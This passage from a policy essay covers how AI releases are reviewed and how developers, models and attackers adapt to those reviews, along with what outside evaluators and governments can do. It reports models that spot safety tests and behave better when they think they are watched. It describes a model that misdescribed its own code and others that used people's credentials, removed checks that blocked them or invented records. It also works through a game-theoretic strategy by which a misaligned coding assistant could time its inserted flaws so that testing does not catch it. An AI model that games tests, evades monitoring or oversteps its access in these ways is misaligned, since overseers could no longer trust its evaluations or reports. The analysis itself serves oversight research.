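Each option on its own is rejected by at least one of the three stakeholders, but all three accept the mixture. The search procedure doesn't have access to the scores, so it starts by proposing a mixture. If a stakeholder rejects it, the procedure tests other mixtures with that person to narrow down where their answer changes from no to yes. It then proposes a mixture that meets all the limits found so far. It doesn't need to find the limits of stakeholders who never object, and good guesses about who will be hardest to satisfy can reduce the number of questions.

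Sometimes the procedure proves that no acceptable mixture exists. If one stakeholder wants at least 60% of traffic to go to one option and another wants at least 60% for the other, further negotiation over those options is pointless. Choo and colleagues conclude that the developer should then add safeguards or create a safer mode of operation. This may be the most useful result for a deadlocked review, because effort then goes into changing the candidate instead of persuading the objector.

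Mixing is much less suitable for severe hazards. The procedure assumes that stakeholders care about averages, but sending 10% of customers to a safe coding agent doesn't protect the other 90% from one that steals passwords. An attacker could keep opening new sessions until they reached the more dangerous version. The procedure also relies on truthful answers, but a reviewer who expects to bargain may reject an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one. More promising options for the coding agent would include a version without access to stored passwords and a version limited to short, supervised sessions. The alignment reviewer could accept either without having to average the harm across customers.

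## How developers, models and attackers adapt to the gates

When a reviewer objects to the coding agent, the developer can change it and submit it again. So far we have assumed that these changes are sincere attempts to fix the problem, even when they undid an earlier approval. But a developer that knows the tests can also look for the easiest change that satisfies each reviewer in turn. The resulting agent may be one that the three reviewers would not all approve if they reviewed it at the same time. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and attackers keep looking for weaknesses after the reviews end.

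### Passing two tests one at a time

In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) study candidates who change themselves to pass a series of tests, as job applicants do between interviews. Once past a test, a candidate no longer has to meet its requirements and can prepare only for the next one. Cohen and colleagues prove that this never takes more effort than meeting all the requirements at once, and it can take much less. A candidate can therefore pass every test without ever meeting all the requirements at the same time.

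In this example with invented numbers, *y* is the coding agent's caution, meaning how readily it refuses doubtful requests, and *x* is its judgement, meaning how well it tells harmful requests from legitimate ones. The misuse reviewer's test A requires a minimum of caution, *y* ≥ 0. The alignment reviewer's test B checks that the agent doesn't refuse too much legitimate work. A more cautious agent needs better judgement to pass B, so the requirement is *y* ≤ *x*·tan 30°, or about 0.58*x*. The agent starts at (−1, 0), which is cautious enough for A but shows too little judgement for B. The effort needed to change the agent equals the distance it moves from that point.

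| Procedure | Cheapest route from (−1, 0) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Pass A unchanged, then move to (−0.75, −0.43) | 0.50 |
| B, then A | Move to (−0.5, −0.29), then to (−0.5, 0) | 0.58 + 0.29 = 0.87 |
| A and B together | Move to (0, 0) | 1.00 |

When the misuse review comes first, the developer waits for approval, then makes the agent less cautious and improves its judgement a little. Passing both tests at once is harder because the two requirements overlap only in a narrow wedge, whose nearest point is its tip at (0, 0). A developer that can change the agent by at most 0.8 succeeds only if the misuse review comes first. The agent it releases has the misuse reviewer's approval but is less cautious than that reviewer required.

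The manoeuvre fails if both reviewers must test the same frozen version, because the version at (−1, 0) fails B and the one at (−0.75, −0.43) fails A. Passing both then takes an effort of at least 1.00, whichever reviewer goes first and however many weeks separate the reviews. Repeating a test without freezing the agent gives less protection. A second misuse test after the alignment review raises the minimum effort only to 0.87, and another alignment test after that raises it to 1.00.

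A developer can follow the same route without meaning to deceive anyone, by answering each complaint as it arrives. How much effort this saves depends on how strongly the tests conflict. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the tests demand opposite changes in one property, and only a very large change in a second property would satisfy both at once. Passing the tests one at a time takes a total change of 3, while passing them together can take a change of any size, depending on how far the second property must move. Caution and judgement could be two such properties, since caution is easy to turn up and down and judgement is hard to improve. There is no saving when the boundaries of the acceptable region meet at 90 degrees or more, or when a candidate starts out failing every test and having more of a property never hurts on any of them.

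Cohen and colleagues assume that candidates know the tests, their order and the cost of every change. Developers know nearly as much about their own tests, but less about those of outside assessors.

Banks have exploited the timing of tests in a similar way. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, describe how European banks report one safety ratio at the end of each quarter and another at the end of each month. Studies cited in the paper found that banks cut back a form of short-term borrowing just before the quarter ended and expanded it again just afterwards. Large US banks must report both ratios daily, which leaves them much less room to do this.

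### Imitation and real improvement

Qiu and Shan find that the best procedure depends on whether the candidate's changes are real, so freezing may not be the best remedy. They study one setting in which the candidate only imitates the property the testers want and another in which it acquires that property. Among procedures that admit no unqualified candidate, the testers want the one that passes the largest number of qualified candidates.

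Against imitation, the best procedure is to set tests stricter than the real standard and give them one at a time in a fixed order. A fixed order lets candidates pass with less imitation, but the stricter tests still keep out the unqualified ones. Suppose every developer can use imitation to shift a candidate's apparent position by at most 0.8, and the testers tighten both requirements by 0.8. An unqualified candidate falls short of at least one real requirement. Meeting the stricter version of that requirement alone would take a shift of more than 0.8, so the candidate fails in any order.

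The stricter tests also block some good agents. For example, an agent at (1.99, 0.80) meets both real requirements and passes the stricter test A, but falls 0.50 short of the stricter test B. To pass both strict tests at once, it would have to move 1.00, which is too far. If it takes A first and then B, it only has to move 0.50. The fixed order therefore lets this good agent through without helping any bad one.

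This result depends on the testers' priorities. If they cared most about passing every qualified candidate, and only then about rejecting unqualified ones, the best procedure against imitation would in general depend on the mix of candidates they expected.

When the changes are real, the testers should set the tests at the real standard and apply them together. Any agent that passes then meets both requirements, even if it didn't before the developer improved it. Stricter tests would only turn away agents that the developer could have repaired. Applying the tests in a fixed order at the real standard would fail, because the agent that ends at (−0.75, −0.43) has become less cautious than it should be. Qiu and Shan show that a random order can work as well as testing together if the candidate never learns which test came first and the boundaries of the acceptable region meet at an angle of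 at least 30 degrees.

For an AI developer, imitation resembles training the coding agent on the test questions, so that it refuses those requests and few others. Improvement resembles a repair that changes how it treats harmful requests in general. The comparison is weak in three places:

- In Qiu and Shan's imitation setting, the candidate's real properties stay as they were. Training on a test changes the model that customers will get, perhaps for the better on similar requests and for the worse elsewhere.
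- Their testers know how much imitation a candidate can afford. Reviewers can only guess, and they may have no scale on which to make an alignment test stricter by 0.8.
- Reviewers often can't tell which kind of change the developer has made.

These weaknesses are a reason to freeze the version when the hazards are severe. If the reviewers underestimate what the developer can afford, unsafe agents will get past the stricter tests, and more will if they can take the tests one at a time. The drawback is that some good agents fail.

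Qiu and Shan also consider candidates that can choose between imitation and real improvement. If imitation takes 0.2 units of effort per unit of distance and real improvement takes 0.5, every candidate imitates. Adding tests to a fixed sequence doesn't solve this, and under the testers' priorities it is counterproductive, because it removes the easier route that good candidates were using. Making imitation as hard as real improvement would help more, which is the main reason to keep some tests secret.

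### Resubmitting until the agent passes

A developer can also get an unsafe agent through by submitting it repeatedly. A version with a 10% chance of passing a test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests (1 − 0.9⁵). The password-stealing agent gets past three reviewers under the one-objection rule 24.3% of the time, so it has a 57% chance of passing at least one of three full rounds of review.

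Real attempts are seldom independent. If a fixed test reliably finds the fault, retrying is useless until the developer changes something. But the developer also learns from each failure. If this raises the chance of passing by five percentage points each time, from 10% on the first attempt to 30% on the fifth, the agent has a 68% chance of passing at least once in the five attempts.

The simplest defence is a record of every attempt. Suppose that 5% of candidates are unsafe, and that an unsafe candidate passes a test 10% of the time and a safe one 90%. A decision-maker who knows only of a single pass would estimate a 0.6% chance that the candidate is unsafe. If the same version had failed four times before passing, the chance would be about 97%. The record also has to show what the developer changed between attempts, because a real repair makes the earlier failures less relevant.

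Limiting the number of attempts is harder, because second chances also help safe candidates. Under the one-objection rule, the three reviewers wrongly stop a safe agent 27.1% of the time. One independent retry would cut this to 7.3%, but would raise the miss rate for hazards that all three could find from 2.7% to 5.3%. With a 5% chance of a hazard, allowing the retry is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 143 times as bad as a false stop. For a hazard that only one specialist can see, the retry raises the miss rate from 24.3% to 42.7%, and that threshold falls to about 20 times. A developer could reasonably allow a retry after a vague objection, but require a documented repair first if a specialist has found a specific problem.

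A limit on official attempts achieves little if the developer has its own copy of the test, because it can practise many times beforehand. Reviewers therefore need some tests that the developer has never seen. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way for tests to leak. Models train on much of the internet, where the most useful tests are the most likely to leave traces, so they may come to recognise a published test even if nobody deliberately trains them on it.

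Even a secret test loses value with use. If the reviewer explains exactly why the agent failed, the developer can train it to pass that test, but if the reviewer explains nothing, the developer doesn't know what to fix. As a compromise, the reviewer could describe the type of fault, share a few examples, and check the repair on examples the developer hasn't seen. A reviewer with five sets of unseen examples could judge about five attempts.

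### Models that recognise tests

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the test has been kept from its developer. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score would be 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

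In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had used a similar method on nine models and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Li's team, which used different records and chose the questions separately for each model. Li's team found that a question that works well on one model can leave another scoring near chance, and that a record looked more or less like a test depending on which company's model had produced it.

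These scores measure what a model can do when asked. To learn whether a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, researchers usually examine its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Both may be underestimates, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

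The research lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

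*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

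Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it tested resistance to malicious planted instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompts. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose sharply raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one sharply lowered it. The test only approximated real situations, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

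Another model did behave differently when told only that it was being tested. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its writer calls very tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The writer at first thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged some runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed what its code did.

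Test awareness can therefore lead reviewers to block a safe model as well as to approve an unsafe one. If a reviewer knows only that a model recognised the test, they can't simply lower its score, because the score may already be too low. They also need to know what the model inferred the test was about and how it behaves in comparable real work.

### Testing a model that plans for the test

Game theory can show how much a developer would learn from testing a model that adapts deliberately. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, releases it only if the tests reveal no security flaws in its code, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gains by writing code with such flaws.

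A misaligned assistant that put flaws into a fixed 1% of its work would almost certainly fail. If the company began with even odds that the assistant was misaligned, a clean result on all 1,000 tests would bring them below 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant can choose its rate of misbehaviour, *p*. If it can't distinguish tests from real work, and being released has no value to it except as a chance to insert flaws, it does best by maximising

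```
(1 − p)^1000  ×  10,000 · p
```

which is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the number of flaws it expects to insert afterwards. The best choice is a rate of about one in 1,000. The assistant then passes 37% of the time and inserts about ten flaws. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the assistant would reduce its rate tenfold. It would still pass 37% of the time, but would insert only about one flaw. Extra tests reduce the damage without making it any more likely that the company catches the assistant.

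If the assistant recognises every test, it behaves well in all of them, and the company learns nothing about how it will behave after release. The tests can still show that it is capable of at least what it did in them.

In the intermediate case, some real tasks may contain a sign that could never occur in a test. If such signs are common, an assistant that sees none can infer that it is probably in a test, so it behaves well until one appears, and running more tests makes no difference. If the giveaways are mainly in the tests, an assistant that sees none may conclude that the work is real, misbehave in a test and get caught. Making tests more realistic is therefore not enough, because real use may have features that no test can copy.

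None of this requires a model to have desires or understanding. Kovařík and colleagues point to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. People wrote that deception into the software, but selection can also produce deception. Researchers evolving digital organisms tried to keep replication rates low by checking them at set times, but the organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during the checks. A developer that trains many versions of a model and keeps those that do best in safety tests might similarly select for versions that recognise the tests.

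The game describes a worst case, and no experiment has shown that today's models plan this way across thousands of tasks. It also assumes that the company notices every flaw, but an assistant could do harm without failing a test if its flaws looked like honest mistakes. peralice's experience with Fable 5.2 shows how easily a reader can accept a model's account of its own work.

### Why the doubt reaches every gate

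Most weaknesses in a review affect one reviewer. If the misuse reviewer has a poor set of test requests, the capability and alignment findings still stand. But a model that recognizes tests can undermine all three reviews by hiding a skill from the capability reviewer, behaving well for the alignment reviewer and refusing the misuse reviewer's requests. It can do this both at the gate before internal use and at the gate before release. When three reviewers shared a blind spot covering 20% of hazards, misses under the one-objection rule rose from 2.7% to 20.2%. A model that hid its hazards in every test would create such a blind spot.

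The arrangements in earlier sections don't remove this problem. Freezing the model ensures only that all the reviewers see the same misleading behaviour. Reviewers who find nothing to object to have no reason to use a veto, and a joint review pools evidence that is all unreliable for the same reason. The developer needs evidence that is reliable even if the model detects that it is being tested.

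Real work provides the most direct evidence of how a coding agent behaves outside tests. In an internal trial, reviewers can monitor the agent on company tasks and compare its behavior with its test results, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. An agent that steals passwords could steal the developer's during such a trial, so reviewers need some confidence in the agent before the trial begins.

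Developers can also look inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found internal signals associated with recognising a test, and changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them. If the coding agent starts taking passwords when the reviewer suppresses such a signal, its earlier good conduct is weak evidence that it is safe. Outside assessors can run this check only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

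A third approach is to search much harder for bad behaviour. OpenAI gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power to look for failures. Infobae reports that the auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records without telling the user. The use of other people's credentials resembles the coding agent's password theft. Finding such failures is usually informative even if the model may have recognised the test, though the warnings experiment shows that a test can also provoke failures that would be rarer in real use. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, and it becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

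Li and colleagues recommend reporting a model's awareness of each test alongside the results. Each reviewer of the coding agent could state in the approval how often the agent mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. The person deciding on the release would then see whether all three approvals had the same weakness.

### Attackers after the release

Human attackers adapt too, and they can make far more attempts than the reviewers did. The coding agent's classifier might, for example, fail in one of every 100,000 conversations where someone asks for an attack tool.

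| Who is asking | Conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse reviewers | 1,000 | 1% |
| A hundred early customers | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| The public | 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that each request succeeds or fails independently. Real attackers learn from their failures and can tell others what worked, so they may need far fewer conversations. The misuse reviewer's approval can be correct about the tests and still be weak evidence about a public release. It would be more useful if the reviewer stated how many users and attempts the evidence covers.

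Staged access uses the same arithmetic by giving the model to a small group first. Against cyberattacks, it also lets the first users fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which an AI developer chooses a release date for attackers and one for defenders, knowing that both will respond as well as they can. Defenders have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and turn it into a working attack.

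Giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much, because they have more steps than attackers. Landolt and colleagues compare a world where everyone has GPT-4o with one where everyone has Claude Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' overall losses hardly change. If defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers have only the previous model, the frequency falls to 0.26 and the defenders' losses fall by more than a quarter. Withholding the model from everyone forgoes this advantage, since both sides stay at the older level.

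Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with different estimates of the models' abilities, and releasing to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. For Mythos Preview, their main calculation gives a head start of about 168 days. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to this model, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release.

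The direction of this result is more believable than the number of days. The estimates of the models' abilities came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, not from measurements. Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves, and the best head start shrinks as that penalty rises. They also assume attackers have nothing better than the previous model throughout the head start. A thief among the early users, or a rival company with an equally capable public model, could end the head start early.

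The argument also doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of misuse. Nobody can protect a population against a new biological weapon within months, the way software companies can patch a browser. When a hazard has no fix, staged access still limits how many people can attempt misuse, but it doesn't give defenders the same chance to remove the weakness before the model's wider release.

### Staged access and the power to withdraw

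A staged release protects people only if the developer uses what it learns at each stage before moving to the next. The coding agent might go first to 100 known software firms, with logs that the reviewers can read. The developer should decide beforehand what would stop the expansion, such as a single confirmed password theft. Otherwise the agent reaches the public on the planned date whatever the early stages reveal. Early stages without incidents can also mislead, because known customers have little reason to attack the agent, and attackers may wait until the public release to exploit a weakness.

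The developer also needs the power to go back a stage. Suppose the alignment reviewer sees signs of password theft in customers' logs and, as in an earlier example, the hazard has about a 27% chance of being real. Restricting the agent for a week while the reviewers investigate takes away a week of access whether or not the hazard is real. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if a week of the hazard would do more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a week of lost access, which is a low bar for a serious hazard. A developer could let any one of the three reviewers order a short restriction, but require all three to approve ending it early or widening access again. If the restriction turned out to be a mistake, customers would lose a few days of service and the reviewers could lift it.

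Speed matters because the harm continues until the developer withdraws the agent. If the agent steals passwords from ten customers a day and the reviewers notice after five days, a decision to withdraw it within one more day limits the total to about 60 customers. Waiting four weeks for a board meeting raises the total to about 330. Customers who rely on the agent will press the developer not to withdraw it, so the developer should keep the previous version ready to replace it and practise the switch before the launch.

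In Landolt and colleagues' game, withdrawing the model doesn't stop an attacker who has already built a working attack from using it on every unpatched system. Withdrawing it from everyone would also slow the defenders who are still writing patches. Closing public access but letting trusted defenders keep theirs may be better, because it restores some of their head start. The developer can do this only if it knows who its users are before the emergency begins, which is one more reason to start with a small group of identifiable users.

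## Stop powers held outside the company

If the coding agent steals customers' passwords and the developer refuses to withdraw it, the three reviewers cannot force the company to act. They are employees, so the company can overrule them, move them to other work or rewrite the policy that gives them their powers. An outside body is harder to overrule if a law or contract gives it some power over the release.

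### What outsiders add and what they cost

An outside reviewer doesn't lose a bonus if the launch slips, and may run tests that the developer hasn't thought of. In the earlier example, three reviewers with a shared blind spot missed 20.2% of hazards, and adding a fourth with the same blind spot reduced this only to 20.0%. Suppose instead that the fourth reviewer is an outsider who doesn't share the blind spot and independently misses 30% of hazards. Then about 6% of hazards get through. If half of the blind spot comes from faulty records that the developer also gives to the outsider, about 13% get through. False stops rise to 34.4% whether the fourth reviewer is an insider, a well-informed outsider or an outsider with faulty records.

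Outsiders often get little time or information. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees of the evaluation non-profit METR and a researcher from another organisation investigated. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator said these AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

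Anthropic has set out four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Few organisations can easily meet all four. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR receives computing credits from the labs it works with, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys. The key was for public models, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model could have done much more damage.

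### Testing, publishing, delaying and forbidding

Suppose an outside evaluator finds the password theft before the launch. If the evaluator can only run tests, it tells the developer and an executive decides what to do. Companies sometimes act on bad news when nobody can make them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so Hatheway goes slightly too far in arguing that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. But an evaluator that can only run tests still depends on the executive's judgement as much as an internal adviser does.

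A right to publish gives the executive another reason to listen. In the earlier example, an executive under launch pressure upheld 60% of correct objections, which led to 14 more misses per 1,000 candidates than a veto would have. If the prospect of bad publicity raised that share to 80%, the number of extra misses would fall to seven, but the executive would probably uphold more mistaken objections too. The public can use a review to argue against a launch only if it is published beforehand. METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model.

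An outside body's power to delay a release corresponds to the delaying veto described earlier, and a power to forbid a release corresponds to the absolute veto, though the developer could challenge the ban in court.

### What governments can already do

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers don't need the European Union's permission to launch these models, but the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission will usually act after a launch, because its AI Office normally doesn't receive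 the developer's report until around the time of launch.

The Code of Practice brings in outside evaluators earlier but gives them no veto. In addition to their own evaluations, signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. In the example framework that METR based on the Code, the company makes the decisions and independent assessment "may inform" them.

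In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Hatheway reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed these agreements. CAISI cannot stop a release, and a company can withdraw from its agreement.

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. The power to forbid a release therefore lay with officials who had not done the testing, rather than with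 CAISI, which does.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The committee receives the auditor's reports and must make sure the company fixes the faults. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method. An auditor who found the password theft could report it to the board but could not block the agent's release.

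State laws mostly work through disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and test results. Audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, can add an outside check on what a company discloses. But an audit usually covers a company's conduct over a period, so it may come long before or after a particular launch, and a bad result won't stop a launch unless someone has the power to act on it. States can also sue, as California did in November over the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make a company more careful about later launches, but it comes after people have been harmed.

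### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company over weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give such evaluators access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could then check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the developer follows its own rules. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

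In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have weaker terms. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

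Embedded evaluators can learn things that no test of a finished model would show. KTVU reported that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. That estimate is relevant to how much time reviewers will have in future, though it provides little evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

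OpenAI's four assessors have narrower terms. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR report reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is fair on the published details, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would find it hard to learn about a problem nobody had written up.

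OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a process for resolving disputes, but the assessors have no veto. Their initial work also concerns models in training and internal use, not the review before public release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, describes a six-week study of whether the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. The study could improve many later reviews without stopping any release.

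| Arrangement in December 2026 | When it acts | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly after launch | The Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Outside evaluation under the EU Code | Before launch, in addition to internal tests | No |
| CAISI testing | Before launch, if the developer agrees | No |
| US export controls | Whenever officials choose | Yes, in effect, as with Fable 5 |
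| White House Accord | During training and deployment | The outside auditor cannot |
| State disclosure and audit laws | Around launch or at intervals | Disclosure or an audit alone cannot |
| METR at Anthropic | Continuously, alongside internal teams | No, but it can publish |
| Assessors at OpenAI | During training and internal use | No, but they can publish within agreed limits |

### A mandatory review with a time limit

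Third Way proposes that no frontier model reach the US public without passing an independent review. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, though Third Way doesn't specify how long the limit should be in its memo. If the limit were 30 days, an agency that blocked the coding agent would then have to produce new evidence or let the block lapse.

CAISI could do the reviews, or the government could license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. Sexton points out that an agency can more easily use classified information, but may be slow and exposed to White House pressure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would use private auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.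 But the bill doesn't require anybody to decide, before each release, whether to block the model. If the auditor missed the password theft or thought it less than catastrophic, the agent would go on sale.

The Fable 5 case makes political misuse the most serious objection to a government veto. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and that Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down. Without an explanation, it is hard to rule out that officials were punishing Anthropic, though these facts don't prove it.

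A veto can be worth having even if it is sometimes misused. Suppose an agency stops the same 130 of 1,000 candidates that the alignment reviewer with a veto stopped in the earlier example, and also blocks 5% of the rest for political reasons. It would have about 15 fewer misses and 114 more false stops than an executive under launch pressure. The agency's veto is therefore better than leaving the decision to the executive if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false stop, up from five without the political blocks. A miss that could kill many people would easily exceed that ratio.

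However, political blocks would favour some companies over others. An official who can hold back a company's product can ask for favours in return, and can approve a dangerous model from a friendlier company. Time limits, published reasons and appeals to a court make such abuse harder. They also make an existing power safer, since the government has already shown that it can stop a model without these safeguards.

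### Amodei's proposal and the waiting period

In June, Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay extends the proposal to training and internal use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

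Covering internal use makes sense for a model like the coding agent, but officials would have to judge models whose risks even the developer has barely measured. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests phasing this in. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for some runs and releases. The government could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that refused.

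Amodei also wants the law to require a version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, lasting 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it. Sixty days include about 43 working days, more than enough for the coding agent's slowest review, a repair and a complete second review. But the wait would restrict only the use of the model to build its successors, so it would not by itself stop the developer from selling the model to the public on the first day.

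Lifland's group estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and also a cap on the computing power used for AI research, because a cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether each model is safe.

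### Standards, small companies and friendly auditors

A government could instead set technical standards without licensing releases. The developer would measure its model by an agreed method, have an assessor check the result, and launch without asking the government's permission. This avoids a political veto, but only works if the standards exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules covers preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Passing such a law early could remove the states' powers before the federal standards were ready. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

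Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out rivals. He also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly warns against a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

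A high threshold addresses part of this, because a startup that builds on somebody else's model would not need a frontier-model licence. The burden falls on a challenger that reaches the frontier with less money. A hypothetical $5 million review adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 5% to that of a $100 million one. Public funding of the reviews would reduce that disadvantage. The worry about who writes the rules applies at least as much to the voluntary system, since the Accord leaves the participating companies to meet and develop standards.

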